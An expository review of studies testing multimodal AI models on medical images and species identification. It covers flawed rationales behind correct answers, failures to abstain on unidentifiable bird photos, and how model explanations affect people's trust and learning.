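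In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (2024), Jin, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 multimodal model, on 207 questions from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each question has a medical image and five possible answers. The researchers prompted the model to describe the image, then give relevant medical knowledge, and finally reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians, each grading the questions in one specialty, rated each of the three parts as correct, partially correct or incorrect, using the journal's official explanations as a reference.

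GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. The physicians scored 77.8% from memory, which isn't significantly different from GPT-4V's score. They scored 95.2% when they could look things up.

GPT-4V gave a rationale with at least one flawed part in 35.5% of its correct answers. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, had the same cause. In another, it chose the right answer without giving a sound reason to rule out a condition that affects the pupils in a similar way.

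Some of these flaws are minor. The 35.5% appears to include parts rated partially correct, a grade that covers descriptions with only small omissions. Physicians also disagreed most about image descriptions. When additional physicians graded the 34 internal medicine cases, agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.47 for image descriptions and 0.70 for reasoning.

The physicians may have missed some flaws. Those who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across the nine specialties. Weaker graders could have overlooked errors, or GPT-4V could have made more errors in the specialties where physicians did well. Jin and colleagues didn't grade the physicians' own reasons, so it is unclear how often a doctor with the right answer would also misdescribe an image.

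### Licensing questions with and without the image

A model can misread an image and still answer correctly if the text of the question contains enough clues. *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this. In tests from October 2023 on sample questions from the United States medical licensing exam, GPT-4V correctly answered 44 of the 51 questions with images. GPT-4, which received only the text, correctly answered 33 of them. The image mattered more on a radiology exam, where GPT-4V correctly answered 19 of 26 image questions and GPT-4 answered seven.

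Yang and colleagues studied GPT-4V's explanations using 150 image questions from AMBOSS, a question bank for medical students. The model answered 95 correctly. A doctor, a nurse and a medical student compared its explanations with expert-written ones, without knowing which was which or whether GPT-4V's answer was right.

| GPT-4V's answer | Preferred the expert | No preference | Preferred GPT-4V |
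|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (95) | 19 | 61 | 15 |
| Wrong (55) | 47 | 8 | 0 |

When GPT-4V answered correctly, raters liked its explanations almost as much as the experts'. They compared whole explanations and looked for individual errors only when the answer was wrong, so this result is consistent with the flaws that Jin and colleagues found.

Of the explanations for the 55 wrong answers, 42 contained a misreading of the image, 25 contained a reasoning error and ten contained made-up information. Some contained more than one of these. Yang and colleagues attribute the 42 wrong answers to the misreadings, but an error in an explanation didn't necessarily cause the wrong answer.

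Their experiment with hints is better evidence. AMBOSS provides a hint for each question, typically a description of the image. The researchers report that 22 of the 55 wrong answers became correct when GPT-4V received the hint. The effect looks larger in their accuracy table, where total correct answers rise from 95 to 129. Either way, GPT-4V corrected many of its errors when given a description of the image. But the hints are meant to guide students to the answer, so they may also have helped with the reasoning.

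Yang and colleagues also tested whether one good explanation reflected the evidence the model had used. The patient in the question had symptoms that fitted both bacterial pneumonia and a blocked artery in the lung. GPT-4V correctly chose pulmonary infarction (lung tissue death from such a blockage) and cited a Hampton hump, a wedge-shaped shadow at the edge of the lung on the X-ray. When the researchers removed the X-ray, the model switched to pneumonia but still mentioned infarction as a possibility.

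The researchers conclude that the explanation wasn't fictional and that the model needed the X-ray. The evidence supports the second claim well for this question, but removing the whole image doesn't show which part of it mattered. GPT-4V could have reacted to something else in the X-ray and mentioned the Hampton hump because textbooks associate it with infarction. Covering only the wedge-shaped shadow would test that possibility.

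### Newer models on medical images

GPT-4V is now several generations old, and newer models score much higher on medical exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. Three of them were significantly less accurate on questions with images than on the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap was not significant, with 96.1% on image questions and 97.6% on the others.

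Japan's board exam for radiologists is a harder test of whether models use the images. GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, from November 2023, scored 45%. Adding the images didn't improve its accuracy, and radiologists rated its responses lower when it had them. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* mentions earlier research in which GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two Gemini 1.5 models also didn't benefit from images. In a different study, of cases from the journal *Radiology*, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better with images.

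*AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* covers models from late 2025. GPT-5.1 still showed no significant benefit from the images, and the Claude models showed a modest one. Gemini 3 Pro made better use of them, and few of its descriptions of the findings received one of the two lowest ratings. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model relied more on the images rather than inferring plausible findings from the question.

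These results can't be compared directly with the 35.5% because the exam and rating scale are different, but they suggest that the problem has become smaller in at least one model. They also show that a high score is poor evidence that a model can read scans. If images add little to a model's accuracy, what it writes about them probably doesn't explain how it reached most of its answers.

### Naming a species and finding its traits

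Biologists identify species by *traits*, observable characteristics such as bill colour or fin shape. *VLM4Bio* (Maruf, Daw and colleagues, 2024) tested the same models on naming species and on identifying, locating and counting traits. Its dataset has about 469,000 questions on 30,000 images of fish, birds and butterflies. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the 12 models, all from 2023.

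| Task | GPT-4V | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InstructBLIP 13B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds: name the species without options | 17.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Birds: choose the species from four | 82.6 | 55.4 | 46.6 | 25 |
| Birds: identify traits | 62.2 | 46.1 | 90.0 | 31.1 |
| Birds: choose the area that shows a trait | 8.1 | 35.4 | 13.9 | 25 |
| Birds: choose the trait in a marked area | 42.3 | 29.6 | 22.7 | 25 |
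| Fish: name the species without options | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Fish: choose the species from four | 35.9 | 32.3 | 26.6 | 25 |
| Fish: identify traits | 82.2 | 45.2 | 20.7 | 50 |
| Fish: choose the area that shows a trait | 29.4 | 18.0 | 26.9 | 25 |
| Fish: choose the trait in a marked area | 28.2 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 25 |
| Fish: count traits, with options | 44.8 | 54.8 | 11.8 | 25 |

Models that did well at one of these tasks didn't always do well at the others. GPT-4V was better at choosing a bird's species than at identifying its traits, but with fish it was much better at identifying traits. InstructBLIP had the highest score of all 12 models on bird traits but did worse than chance at locating them.

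The trait scores for fish can make models look better than they are. The questions ask whether each of ten traits is present, and Maruf and colleagues note that almost every fish picture shows traits such as an eye, a head and a mouth, so a model that always answered "yes" would score well. The answer key also comes from a table of each species' traits, so the questions test knowledge of the species more than the ability to see traits in the photograph. The bird questions are harder because they ask about colours, patterns and shapes.

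The location scores may understate what a model can see. The candidate areas are boxes, apparently given as coordinates, so a model could see the bill clearly but not know which coordinates correspond to it. GPT-4V also tended to apologise or write that it couldn't make out the organism precisely, and such replies earned no credit, which probably explains why it scored only 8.1% when guessing would give 25%. Scores on the species questions without options may also be too low, because those questions required the scientific name, so "green sunfish" didn't count for *Lepomis cyanellus*.

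When the model was given answer options, accuracy also depended on how similar the options were. On 200 bird questions with species from different genera, GPT-4o was right 68% of the time. When all the species were from the same genus (a group of closely related species), it was right 40.5% of the time.

In another test, models described the specimen before choosing its species. GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 78.8% to 87.4% on birds but fell from 34.4% to 18.8% on fish. LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy on birds fell from 44.2% to 33.4%. These results would make sense if a model's description helps only when it is accurate enough, but the researchers didn't grade the descriptions.

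Maruf and colleagues also replaced the correct species in the answer options with "None of the above". On butterflies, GPT-4V chose this option 50.4% of the time and GPT-4o only 4.6%, although GPT-4o identified far more butterflies correctly when the right species was listed (56.4% against 13.2%). However, "None of the above" was always the correct answer in this test, so a model that is generally reluctant to name a species had an advantage.

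### When a photograph can't settle the species

Some photographs don't contain enough information to identify the species. The bird may be partly hidden, or it may be one of two species that birders tell apart by their calls. In the second case, no visible feature has a likelihood ratio far from 1, so a model that names one of the two species can't give a visual reason that is both true and distinguishing. The model should abstain and say that the identification requires a sound recording.

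*RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. It used 3,253 photographs from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers identify wildlife together. The volunteers had agreed on a genus at most for each bird, and their comments explained why: the image quality was poor, the angle was bad or the view obstructed, or they would have needed to hear the bird. For comparison, it also included 31,885 identifiable photographs from the same genera, covering 3,442 species.

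Gemini 2.5 Pro named the correct species for 12.7% of the identifiable birds and GPT-5 for 10.4%, both with minimal reasoning effort. The four open multimodal models scored between 1.5% and 6.7%. BioCLIP, a matching model trained on images of organisms, reached 17.0%. The models weren't given the location, which birders normally know. Classification improved greatly when the researchers limited the candidates to species likely to occur there.

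The researchers had each model abstain whenever its probability for the top species fell below a threshold. They measured how well these probabilities separated unidentifiable photographs from identifiable ones using AUROC, scaled here so that 50 is chance. The six multimodal models scored between 39 and 46, so they tended to be slightly more confident about the unidentifiable photographs.

Better classifiers weren't reliably better at abstaining. Of the ten matching models, BioCLIP was the best classifier but scored 49.6 on abstention, while SigLIP had the highest abstention score (53.2) and the lowest species accuracy (3.7%). Lawrence and colleagues report a non-significant correlation of 0.60 between classification and abstention for these models, but the scores in their tables give a correlation of about −0.2. With only ten models, neither figure is good evidence of a link.

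The two sets of photographs also contain different mixes of birds, which may affect the abstention scores. Crows, gulls, kingbirds and a few other common groups make up much of the unidentifiable set, whereas the identifiable set includes many rare species. Every model in the main comparison identified the genus more accurately in the unidentifiable set, so models may have been more confident on those photographs because they recognize these genera more easily. Comparing photographs within each genus would remove much of the difference in the mix of birds.

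The models seldom abstained in words when asked an ordinary question about the species, and small changes to the question had a large effect. InternVL3's abstention rate on the unidentifiable photographs could range from about 3% to 23% across questions with the same meaning. Telling Qwen2.5-VL to refuse if unsure raised its average rate from 15% to 67%, but the same instruction may also make it refuse to identify birds it could have named.

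When the open models did abstain, they often gave the wrong reason. Qwen2.5-VL cited image quality in every case where quality was the problem, but also in 42% of the cases where the problem was the angle or an obstructed view. The models hardly ever gave the need to hear the bird as a reason. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the training data contains few examples where sound matters.

A wrong reason here can lead the user to take a sharper photograph when only a recording would help. But the reference reasons are imperfect too. The researchers extracted them from the comments with automatic text patterns, and an expert checked only some of them. A photograph can also have more than one problem.

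### Effects on trust and learning

If a model can be right for the wrong reasons, it matters how people respond to those reasons. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) studied generated text that explains charts and heatmaps of what a predictive model relied on. The 128 participants saw seven such visualisations, once without text and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. They rated their understanding of the model and their trust in its prediction from 1 to 5.

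With the text, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier run with 63 people and explanations by GPT-4o had similar effects. Only one of the seven cases involved a photograph, which showed a circuit board with a heatmap over a suspected defect. That case had the largest gain in understanding, at 0.53 points.

These ratings measure how well people thought they understood. Truss and colleagues didn't test comprehension or vary the accuracy of the text, and they acknowledge that a logical-sounding explanation could create an illusion of understanding. The circuit board text also included the original study's finding that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which alone could make people trust the prediction more.

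So the study shows that explanations can raise trust, but not whether that trust is justified. In an experiment by He and colleagues, participants accepted most of a model's wrong answers when they saw its explanations without scores for Visual Fidelity or Contrastiveness.

Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, tested whether explanations teach people to classify. They recruited 1,200 people to identify three similar species of wild bee. Each person classified ten photographs alone, ten with help from an image classifier and ten more alone. The participants were divided into six groups of 200, which received different kinds of help:

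- the predicted species only;
- the prediction with the classifier's confidence;
- the prediction and confidence with small image patches, marked green if the visual concept they represented was relevant and red if it wasn't (two groups, with different methods for choosing the relevant concepts);
- the prediction and confidence with the three most similar training photographs (two groups, again with different methods).

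All six groups were more accurate with help. The groups that saw explanations did no better than those that saw only a prediction, and nobody did noticeably better in the last round than in the first. The explanations therefore didn't visibly teach participants anything, although tiredness may have hidden a small effect.

The explanations may also have made some errors more persuasive. When the classifier was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong species. The table shows how often participants agreed with the classifier in those cases.

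| Help | Agreement with wrong predictions (%) |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 47.3 |
| Prediction and confidence | 52.3 |
| Image patches, two methods | 47.7 and 45.3 |
| Similar photographs, two methods | 63.0 and 69.1 |

Similar photographs seem to have been especially convincing, while the patches made little difference. The photographs came from the classifier's training images and matched its prediction, so they could make a wrong label look well supported. But in Chiaburu and colleagues' study, a wrong prediction always came with a wrong explanation, so the results can't show whether a correct explanation would have helped people notice the error.

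The study also provides little evidence about written explanations, because none of the groups received one. A sentence can describe how the bees differ. For example, *Andrena fulva* is fuzzy and orange on both thorax and abdomen, while the other two species have a shiny brown abdomen. *CoProNN* (2024), which describes one of the two patch methods, uses phrases such as "fuzzy dark orange bee" to generate its example images. Participants saw the resulting patches and had to work out which feature each one was meant to show.
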